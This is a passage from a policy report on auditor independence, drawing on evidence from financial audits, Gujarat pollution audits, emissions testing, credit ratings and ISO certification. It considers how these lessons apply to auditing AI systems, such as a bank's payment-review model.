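In *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, Shroff studied companies that had no American listing, and so were not subject to SEC or PCAOB rules, but whose foreign auditors were open to PCAOB inspection. These inspections began abroad in 2005. After the PCAOB inspected their auditor, the quality of these companies' accounts improved compared with matched companies that were similar in other observable respects. This suggests that inspection changes how an audit firm works in general,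 not just how carefully it handles the files an inspector might open.

Clients and investors appear to value inspections too. *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2017) found that inspected foreign auditors gained 4% to 6% in market share over uninspected competitors once their inspection reports became public. A 2011 working paper by Carcello, Carver and Neal, described in InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections*, found that a company's share price fell significantly when it emerged that the PCAOB could not inspect its foreign auditor.

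The research review *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* concludes that the evidence on balance favours inspections, although most of that evidence concerns this one American board. It also warns of "revolving doors", where an inspector who hopes for a better-paid job at an audit firm may treat that firm leniently.

### What a deficient audit is

The most widely used measure of an audit firm's performance is the share of its inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed an opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. The figures below are combined for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

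| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient audits, Big Four | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Smaller firms have higher deficiency rates than the Big Four. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* gives 2025 rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, compared with 13% for KPMG, the weakest of the Big Four. The average for all inspected firms was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

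In its report on Deloitte, which had 3 deficient audits out of 64, the PCAOB (2026) explains that most deficiencies do not necessarily mean the company's accounts are materially wrong. So these figures don't mean that a third of the accounts BDO approves are false. An auditor who never visits a warehouse lacks evidence that the goods are there, but they may all be there. Similarly, an audit of the bank's payment reviewer that tests only 20 cases is deficient even if the reviewer follows the policy perfectly. The inspectors also choose audits largely by risk, so the rates don't describe a firm's average work.

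In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, questions the one-year fall from 20% to 8%. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been about 17%. EY's rate dropped from 28% to 5%, and Kramer puts the odds that chance explains this at 1 in 6,000. The board also dated the four firms' reports up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier it had dated them all on the same day. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board, or possibly the SEC, to remove findings, but acknowledges that he is speculating about a confidential process.

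Kramer's case is a little weaker than it looks, because the trend starts in 2022. The deficiency rate was only 12% in 2020, so a low rate has a precedent, even if such a sudden fall doesn't. The firms may also have improved. But outsiders can't tell from the deficiency rate whether auditors improved or inspectors became more lenient, and the same would be true of any published pass rate for AI audits.

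### Wirecard, BF Borgers and the Big Four

In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash, supposedly held in the Philippines, probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly. Germany already had a public audit regulator, which fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. An auditor can go through the steps of a check and still miss a fraud if the client controls the source of the evidence.

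In May 2024 the SEC accused BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm, of deliberate, wholesale failures in audits and reviews used in more than 1,500 company filings. Staff allegedly copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and the SEC permanently barred both from practising before it. PCAOB inspectors had already reported serious deficiencies in the firm's audits, but it kept signing off accounts until the SEC barred it.

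Reform has not reduced concentration either. By Kramer's account, the Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Pre-appointment hearing with the Government's preferred candidate for the Chair* (2026), Jayne-Anne Gadhia, the candidate to chair Britain's audit regulator, recalled that there were eight big firms when she trained as an accountant. Andersen's collapse reduced the number from five to four. If a regulator barred one of the four today, hundreds of large companies would be looking for an auditor among the other three, and some of those firms might be barred from accepting because they sell the companies consulting. The largest firms can therefore reasonably expect a fine at worst, which lowers their L.

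### The regulators in late 2026

An attempt in Congress to abolish the PCAOB failed in 2025, but the SEC has since replaced all but one of its board members. The board cut its 2026 budget by 9% to $362.1 million and roughly halved its members' pay (Bloomberg Tax, 2025, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%*). In November 2026 it approved a strategy that runs to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC still has to approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

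Enforcement has also slowed. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and that its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million. Enforcement has not stopped, however. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (2026) reported a mass removal in November. In August the board said it would close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

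The method of inspection is changing too. Logothetis wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to find risky clients, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could let the board inspect more audits with fewer people. It would also give firms some influence over where inspectors look. If a firm's reviewers overlook a bad audit, the board may not inspect it.

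A new standard for audit firms' quality controls takes effect on 15 December, after the SEC approved amendments to it in November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The original version would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their controls. In June, the PCAOB proposed dropping that requirement (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

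Britain spent eight years planning a stronger audit regulator and then dropped the plan. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, a review by John Kingman recommended replacing the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) with a new Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority. Conservative ministers accepted the idea in 2019, and the Labour government promised the necessary law in 2024. On 19 January 2026 the responsible minister, McDougall, told Parliament that the government would not go ahead (McDougall, 2026, *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation*). McDougall's reasons were that some of the measures would raise companies' costs, audits had improved since Carillion, and Parliament was short of time.

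Gill, in *The government is wrong to ditch plans for the Audit and Reporting Governance Authority*, accepts that the FRC has improved but argues that it can't give itself the powers it lacks. Nearly 40% of its income comes from voluntary contributions by those it regulates. It can discipline company directors only if they are members of the accountancy profession, and it can request information about private companies but not demand it. The FRC's chair at the time, Jan du Plessis, called the decision to drop the new authority a "missed opportunity" in Bloomberg Tax's *UK Should Have Replaced Audit Watchdog, Its Chairman Says* (2026). The government still intends to give the FRC a statutory basis when Parliament has time, but has set no date.

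### From company accounts to AI policies

An AI auditor has much the same incentives as Andersen had, since the client pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Public inspection of auditors, the reform with the best evidence behind it, would transfer fairly well to AI audits. An inspector could check an audit of the bank's payment reviewer to see who drew the sample, whether the tested version was the live one, and whether the report matches the failures found. The auditor would have to keep its test records, as financial auditors keep working papers. New York City's law on hiring tools does not provide for such an inspector.

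AI policies, however, lack the settled criteria that accounts have. Every American listed company follows the same accounting rules, so inspectors can judge 64 Deloitte audits by one standard and compare the result with KPMG's. One bank's AI policy may require escalating payments above $1 million and another's may set the threshold at $250,000, while a hospital's policy has nothing to do with payments. An inspector could still compare how carefully auditors worked, but a reader couldn't compare two clean reports without seeing both policies, which banks are unlikely to publish.

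Accounts also cover a year that has ended, so an auditor's opinion on them stays valid unless new evidence about that year turns up. Someone who relies on an AI certificate mostly wants to know about future decisions. If a bank edits its AI reviewer's instructions once a month, a test in December covers only the last of the year's twelve versions, and by January the bank is using a version that no auditor has seen. The auditor's opinion on internal controls has a similar weakness because it applies to a single date at the end of the year, but a company's approval procedures usually change more slowly than a language model's instructions.

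Financial auditors can often confirm a figure with someone outside the company. EY could have asked a bank whether Wirecard's €1.9 billion existed. No outsider has a record of whether a payment should have been referred to a senior employee. False accounts also tend to be discovered when the company runs out of cash, as Enron did, whereas breaches of a payments policy often have no such visible result.

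The two kinds of audit also treat small errors differently. A financial auditor can ignore a $10,000 mistake in a company with $1 billion in profits because it would not change an investor's decision. But a single $10,000 payment to a sanctioned company can be a serious breach, whatever the bank's size.

American auditors had also worked under a legal duty for almost 70 years before the PCAOB began to inspect them, and the board started by adopting the profession's existing auditing standards. A public inspector of AI audits would have to write much of its own set of standards before it could call an audit deficient.

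## Who appoints, pays and licenses the auditor

American companies still paid for their own audits after the post-Enron reforms, so the record since 2002 can't show what happens when someone else pays. The closest evidence is a field experiment with polluting factories in India. Studies of car-emissions tests and credit ratings address some of the questions it leaves open.

### The Gujarat experiment

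In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditor measured pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, then sent the readings to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

On paper, the safeguards were stricter than those in New York City's law on hiring tools. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, limited a team to 15 factories a year, and could disqualify an auditor who filed false readings. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row.

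Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) showed in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the system still produced unreliable reports. Auditors and factories told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At the lower prices, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

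The researchers and the regulator then tried a different system. They took 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, and moved a randomly chosen half of them to new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Factories under the old rules reported paying 24,000 on average.
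- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

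Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported airborne particle levels just under the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it, at 73% of these factories. The colleges found levels in that range at only 19%. They found 59% of the factories over the limit, whereas the auditors had reported 7%.

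Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting probably continued under the new rules, since auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall came from water pollutants, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to about 0.11.

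The heaviest polluters made nearly all the reductions, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's pattern of penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded it more than tenfold. Making audits more honest seems to have changed the factories' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

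### Which of the changes mattered

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at the factories they were assigned than at the ones that hired them. So the new rules didn't work by bringing in more honest people. This is a problem for the British plan to begin by certifying individual auditors, because Gujarat's auditors were already certified.

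Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they have only clues about how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, although this evidence is weaker because every assigned auditor got the new pay at the same time. Audit firms also became more accurate at factories under the old rules after the colleges had checked one of their clients in that group, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

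The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories could choose their auditors, auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency, even with backchecks. In the deterrence condition, random assignment lowers G because a lenient report no longer wins the next contract, and backchecks raise p. If each of a team's 15 factories has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, a team that invents all its readings has a 96% chance of being backchecked at least once.

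A bank supervisor could copy much of this for the payment reviewer by drawing the auditor at random, paying a fixed fee from a common fund, and having a second auditor repeat one audit in five. The repeat could be more exact than in Gujarat, where waste water changes between visits, because the 3,000 logged decisions stay the same unless somebody tampers with the log.

Paying for accuracy would be harder because a chemical concentration has one true value, whereas two competent auditors may disagree about whether the policy required an escalation. An auditor paid for agreeing with a second auditor would try to guess the second one's conclusion. The supervisor could avoid this by paying the bonus only for accuracy on rules with clear answers, such as the $1 million threshold.

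An auditor also needs more time to learn a bank's systems than a textile factory's chimneys. For audits with high starting costs, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the auditor for more than a year. They estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, but these figures are tentative and don't indicate what an AI audit would cost.

Two other weaknesses would carry over to AI audits. Roughly 30% of the factories filed no audit in a given year, under either set of rules, and the dirtiest ones may have been more likely not to file. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with the auditors.

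Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff have a say in the choice, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong. The factories pay a fixed fee.

Ten years later, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. The rules bar auditors from examining their own work or that of relatives and business partners, and leave audit fees to later guidelines. They also say an auditor's duties include audits assigned by a project's owner, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary on the legal blog Law and Other Things, argues that unclear lines of authority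 and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Emissions tests in New York

Random assignment removes the client's choice of auditor. Under New York State's car-emissions program, drivers could choose who tested their cars. The state licensed private garages, dealers and petrol stations to run the tests and fixed the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Stations therefore couldn't attract drivers by charging less, but they could do so by passing more cars.

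*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each extra station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra station turned about one failure in a hundred into a pass. The effect was slightly larger after controlling for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

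They could not assign competitors to stations at random, so something else about crowded areas might have raised the pass rates. To check, they looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organisations' vehicles, such as those run by police departments and electricity companies. These stations had no customers to lose and did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. New stations, which still had to find customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

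A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to that station the next year. Most stations also repaired cars and made far more from repairs than from tests. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost more than $2,200 a year, and about half of that was typically gross profit. A station that failed the car in an $11 test therefore risked losing about $1,100 a year in gross profit, much as Andersen would have risked its consulting fees by objecting to Enron's accounts. An AI auditor that also sells advice or insurance to its clients similarly risks losing that business if it fails them.

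In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover inspections of the stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition still raised pass rates during the study period, so licensing and a fixed price were not enough to prevent this while drivers could choose the station. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest when they had a licence, a fixed price and no way to compete for clients. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that the client's choice of auditor explains the different results, but both support that explanation.

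A driver suffers almost none of the harm from a false pass, whereas a supervisor can punish a bank whose payment reviewer breaks the rules. The bank's risk managers may therefore want a strict auditor. But a project team that needs a certificate before a launch date has much the same interest in a lenient auditor as a driver with a failing car.

### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Strobl and Xia (2011), whose study Duflo and colleagues summarise, compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

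This study comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of who pays. Both agencies rated the same companies, so differences between companies can't explain the gap. The agencies may have used different methods, but there is no obvious reason why a difference in method would grow with the amount of business at stake.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), as Bennett and colleagues report, found that credit ratings rose and became less accurate after a third agency entered the market. More AI auditors would relieve the capacity shortage, but if clients choose among them, competition could have the same effect on AI certificates.

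One attempted remedy was a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies that required payment upfront. An agency that has already been paid doesn't lose that fee by giving a bad rating, but it can still lose the next fee.

An inaccurate rating also tends to come to light when a highly rated borrower defaults, but a wrong certificate for the bank's reviewer may never be discovered. Reputation is therefore likely to discipline AI auditors less than it does rating agencies, and it did not prevent those agencies from issuing inflated ratings.

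### The White House accord

The most prominent American scheme for auditing AI developers, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, lets each developer choose its own auditor. President Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, published this set of voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI.

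The companies promised to set up internal controls and to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also promised to have outsiders assess those controls and an independent board committee review each company's progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

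The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor, set up its own team to watch over model safety, and publish a schedule for its technical controls |
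| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check compliance |

There is no deadline for finishing an audit. Oddly, each company can hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards in place. The company writes those standards itself, so it may end up choosing the auditor, the fee and the criteria.

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, writes in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord also doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep the promise by hiring a specialist with no other ties to it, and another by hiring the firm that helped design its controls. Schellman sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter requirements, but that doesn't change what the accord leaves out.

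The table compares the accord with the two schemes that researchers have studied.

| Scheme | Who appoints | Who pays | Who licenses | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | The state regulator | The state regulator, with fines or closure |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool, at a flat rate | The state regulator | The state regulator, with fines or closure |
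| New York emissions tests | The driver | The driver, at a fixed price | The state | The state, by requiring repairs |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Nobody | The developer's own staff and board |

The accord is no stricter than Gujarat's old rules on any of the four questions, and it is weaker on licensing and enforcement. The best reason to expect better results is publicity. Six of the most closely watched companies in the world will each hire an auditor at the same time, and an audit firm that misses something serious could lose its reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in a market with a few large auditors, but they add that recent American history suggests it isn't enough without a regulator.

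### Bills that would license the auditors

Legislators have drafted schemes with more legal force. Under Illinois Senate Bill 315, audits of AI developers begin in 2028. Federal drafts from June and July 2026 would have licensed "independent verification organisations" check developers' work.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer could use the certificate in its defence if sued over injury or damage. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors.

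A licence gives an auditor something to lose, which raises L. A public register makes it easier to find out who signed a bad report. But the testers in New York and the auditors in Gujarat were licensed or certified, and many still gave clients the results they wanted. If developers can choose among several licensed bodies, each body has a reason to be slightly more lenient than the others.

A legal defence makes this pressure stronger. If a certificate saves a developer an expected $20 million in damages, the developer would pay much more for an easy certifier than it would if the certificate were only a badge to show customers. Developers may not volunteer for a strict examination unless they get something valuable in return, but a legislature could offer the defence only to those that accept an assigned auditor. This would keep the incentive to take part and remove the incentive to shop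 around.

The licensing authority also has to find out which certifiers are lenient. It could recheck a random sample of their work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Otherwise it will mostly learn about a bad certifier after something has gone wrong.

### What a bank learns from a developer's audit

The accord and the bills on developer audits concern the companies that build AI models, so a bank can learn something from these audits about the model it buys. The bank's validators could ask the vendor which version the auditor examined, which controls it tested, what it left out and which failures it found. A small bank that could never demand an audit of a leading AI company would benefit most.

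None of this covers the bank's payment reviewer, because the developer's auditor examines only the vendor's side. If an employee enters the escalation threshold as $10 million instead of $1 million, the reviewer will approve payments that it should escalate, however well the developer controls its models. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that it is hard even to predict how people will use an AI system in different settings.

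The developer's audit may not cover the bank's copy of the model either. Meta has signed the accord, but a bank can download one of its open-weight models, alter it and run it on its own computers, where Meta doesn't monitor it. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories, so the accord doesn't help a bank that uses a model built by either of them.

A bank therefore needs a separate audit of its deployed system, and someone must decide who appoints and pays that auditor. The accord does not prevent a supervisor from using a different arrangement for banks.

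### Alternatives to payment by the client

Every bank that uses AI for regulated decisions could pay a levy into a shared fund that pays the auditors at a fixed rate. With 100 banks and an average audit cost of $200,000, the audits would cost $20 million a year. Repeating one in ten audits would add $2 million, bringing the average levy to $220,000 per bank.

Careful banks would complain that they were paying for careless ones. To address this, the fund could scale each bank's contribution to the number and risk of its systems, and charge for a second audit when a bank fails the first. But a levy doesn't achieve much if the bank still picks the auditor, because the auditor's income would still depend on pleasing the bank. The levy that funds the PCAOB pays for inspectors, but listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

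**Assignment by a public body.** The supervisor, or an agency working for it, could draw an auditor for each bank. Banks would worry about getting someone who doesn't understand their systems or who also works for a rival. Limiting the draw to auditors who have passed a competence test and have no conflict of interest with the bank can reduce both risks.

The pool of qualified AI auditors is small, but it may not need to be large. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms available in its first year and 34 in its second. Britain alone has more specialist AI assurance firms than that, although many probably couldn't audit a bank.

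A random draw also makes lenient auditors easier to spot. If auditors choose their clients, an auditor that fails few of them may just have better clients. Auditors should find problems at similar rates if the agency assigns clients at random. Suppose 20% of banks fail on average and one auditor fails only 1 of its 40. An auditor of average strictness would fail one or none by luck about 1 time in 700, so the agency would have good reason to repeat some of that auditor's work.

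The agency might prefer lenient auditors, for example if a wave of failed audits would embarrass it. Gujarat addressed this by having software draw the auditors. The agency could still favor lenient auditors when deciding whom to approve for the list, so it would also have to publish its reasons for admitting or removing each one.

Political resistance may be the larger obstacle. In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to certain complex debt products. The final law left the decision to the SEC after a study, and the SEC never set up the board.

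Banks and vendors could set up a clearinghouse, a nonprofit office that matches each audit request with an auditor, holds the fee until the auditor delivers the report, and stores the result. If 50 banks use the same model, the vendor could open its records to one auditor instead of answering the same questions 50 times. Each bank would then pay only for an examination of its own instructions, data and staff. The industry could start a clearinghouse without a new law.

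The clearinghouse's members would also fund and run it, an arrangement uncomfortably similar to the peer reviews that American audit firms gave one another before 2002. Supervisors could demand seats on its board and the right to repeat any audit. If members could still reject the auditor assigned to them, the clearinghouse would do little more than list auditors.

An insurer that covers losses from a bank's AI system could hire and pay the auditor before setting the premium. The insurer, unlike the bank, would lose money if the auditor missed an expensive fault. American insurers have inspected steam boilers on a similar basis since the nineteenth century.

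As with AIUC, the insurer has little reason to pay for a search for breaches that lead to no claim. A supervisor could require the auditor to check the whole policy and report every breach, with the bank paying the extra cost. Because the bank would be paying for work in which the insurer has no interest, someone other than the bank should still choose the auditor. Insurers competing for the bank's business might also accept a superficial audit to win the contract, as long as the premium covers the risk.

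**Payment by customers.** The banks that buy a vendor's model could hire an auditor together. They want to know about the model's faults before they rely on it, much as investors want accurate ratings. But each bank would be tempted to let the others pay and then read the report. To discourage this, the group could give the report only to members, and supervisors could ask every bank for equivalent evidence.

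The vendor could refuse access, but a group of 50 banks is harder to turn away than one. This arrangement works only for the vendor's part of the system. The bank's own part affects its account holders, who rarely know that an AI system reviewed their payments and have no practical way to hire an auditor together.

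## Standards bodies, management-system certificates and accreditation

An auditor chosen by lottery and paid from a common fund still needs written requirements to check the bank against, and the supervisor needs a way to tell which auditors are competent. Older industries split this work among three kinds of organisation. A standards body writes the requirements, a certification body checks firms against them and issues certificates, and an accreditation body checks that the certification bodies are competent.

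### From ISO to the vendor's certificate

The main international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and its sister organisation for electrical technology, the IEC, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the responsibilities, procedures and records an organisation uses to control its AI. CEPA, a think tank, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate holders, though some certificates cover only part of a company's AI work.

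| Role | Example | Whom it checks | Rules for doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | ISO and IEC | Nobody | None |
| Certification body | BSI | The vendor or the bank, against ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
| Accreditation body | UK Accreditation Service | BSI | ISO/IEC 17011 |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of all management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems, and ISO (2025) expects accreditation bodies to use it when they assess certifiers. According to IEC (2025), the standard covers the certification of organisations that provide, develop or use AI, so the bank and its vendor could each seek a certificate.

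The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI, which already held a Dutch accreditation when it announced the UKAS one (BSI, 2025). BSI added an American accreditation in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) wrongly calls the UKAS accreditation the world's first and dates the news to 27 January 2026, two months after BSI announced it.

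BSI completed a pilot in which UKAS assessors watched certifiers audit clients in Britain, the US, China and India. UKAS reported at one point that seven certifiers, including Schellman, were close to finishing and that 12 more were applying.

When UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, watches an audit, it learns whether the auditors can do the job. It learns less about how they work unobserved, because they know they are being watched. In Gujarat, by contrast, engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat auditors' pollution readings. Accreditation also leaves vendors free to choose and pay their own certifiers, so a vendor that dislikes a strict certifier can switch to another accredited one.

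Accreditation bodies evaluate one another under international agreements, much as American audit firms reviewed each other before 2002. The incentives are better, since UKAS is a nonprofit national body and competes much less with its reviewers than Deloitte did with Andersen. But neither the accreditation body that oversees a certifier nor that body's reviewers ordinarily test an AI system.

### A certification audit

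The vendor first defines the scope, for example "development and operation of the payments model at the London office", and can leave out other products or offices, as with any audit.

The auditors spend most of the first stage reading the vendor's AI policy, its risk assessments, its assessments of how its systems could affect people, and its "statement of applicability". In that statement, the vendor lists which of the 38 controls in the annex to ISO/IEC 42001 it applies and justifies leaving out the rest. One of these controls is keeping records of where training data came from.

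In the second stage, the auditors check whether staff do what the documents describe. They might pick a recent model update and ask for its risk assessment, its test results and the name of the person who approved it. They have time to check only a sample of changes. If the vendor made 60 changes last year and skipped the approval for three, an auditor who checks five at random has a 23% chance of finding at least one of the unapproved changes.

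The auditors grade any failure to meet the standard as major or minor. The vendor has to correct major failures before it can get the certificate, but needs only a plan for correcting minor ones. Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate. It normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year.

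### What the certificate claims

The certificate means that auditors found, from the evidence they sampled, that the vendor's management system met ISO/IEC 42001 within the stated scope. It does not certify that any model is accurate, safe or lawful. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to stop clients from printing the certification mark on a product or its packaging, because buyers might think that someone had tested the product. Product certificates come under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065.

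This does little to protect the bank. Suppose the certified vendor of the bank's payment reviewer releases an update that makes the model more likely to decide cases by itself. The vendor assesses the risks, runs its usual tests, records the results and has the right manager approve the release. But none of the tests covers the bank's rule on escalating large, risky payments, and the new version starts approving some payments that it should escalate.

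The vendor has followed its procedures throughout, so its certificate remains valid. When the bank complains, the vendor logs the complaint, finds the cause and changes its test plan. At the next surveillance audit, this record could count in the vendor's favour, because the standard requires an organisation to correct its failures. A management-system auditor would reasonably judge the process healthy, even though a bank supervisor would find that policy had been breached for a month.

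A certificate for the bank would come closer to showing that its AI follows policy, since it would cover the bank's own instructions and staff. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives, so the bank could require its reviewer to catch 95% of the payments that need escalation. With 2,000 such payments a year, the reviewer could miss 100 and still meet the target. The auditors would check that the bank measures the rate, reports it to managers and acts when it falls below 95%, but they would not normally have grounds to demand 99.9%.

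The vendor's certificate is still somewhat useful to the bank's validators because it suggests that the vendor keeps a version history, has someone in charge of changes and records incidents. The validators need all three and might otherwise have to take them on trust.

### Do certified firms perform better?

Certified firms may do better than others because certification improved them, or because well-run firms are more likely to apply. A bank choosing a vendor can use the certificate as evidence in either case. A government that wants to make certification compulsory needs the first explanation to be true, because a certificate that every firm holds no longer distinguishes the well-run firms.

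ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have a useful track record, but researchers have studied older management-system standards for workplace safety, quality and the environment. The safety study most clearly separates the effect of certification from the tendency of safer workplaces to seek it, and it finds both. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel linked OHSAS 18001 safety certificates to American injury records. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others. After certification, their injuries and illnesses fell by about a further 20% compared with similar uncertified workplaces.

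*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Some of the growth may have come from using the certificate in marketing. *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) followed American factories for 11 years and found that certified ones grew faster, but operational improvements did not explain the growth. The gain was larger where buyers had more trouble judging suppliers for themselves.

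Legal compliance is closer to what the bank cares about, but the evidence on it conflicts. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied more than 3,000 American plants covered by the Clean Air Act. After modelling which plants were likely to adopt the environmental standard ISO 14001, they found that plants that adopted it complied better with the law than they otherwise would have. Blackman (2012), in *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?*, used data on more than 80,000 Mexican facilities and found no such benefit. Recently fined plants were more likely to seek ISO 14001 certification, but after certification, regulators fined them about as often as similar uncertified plants.

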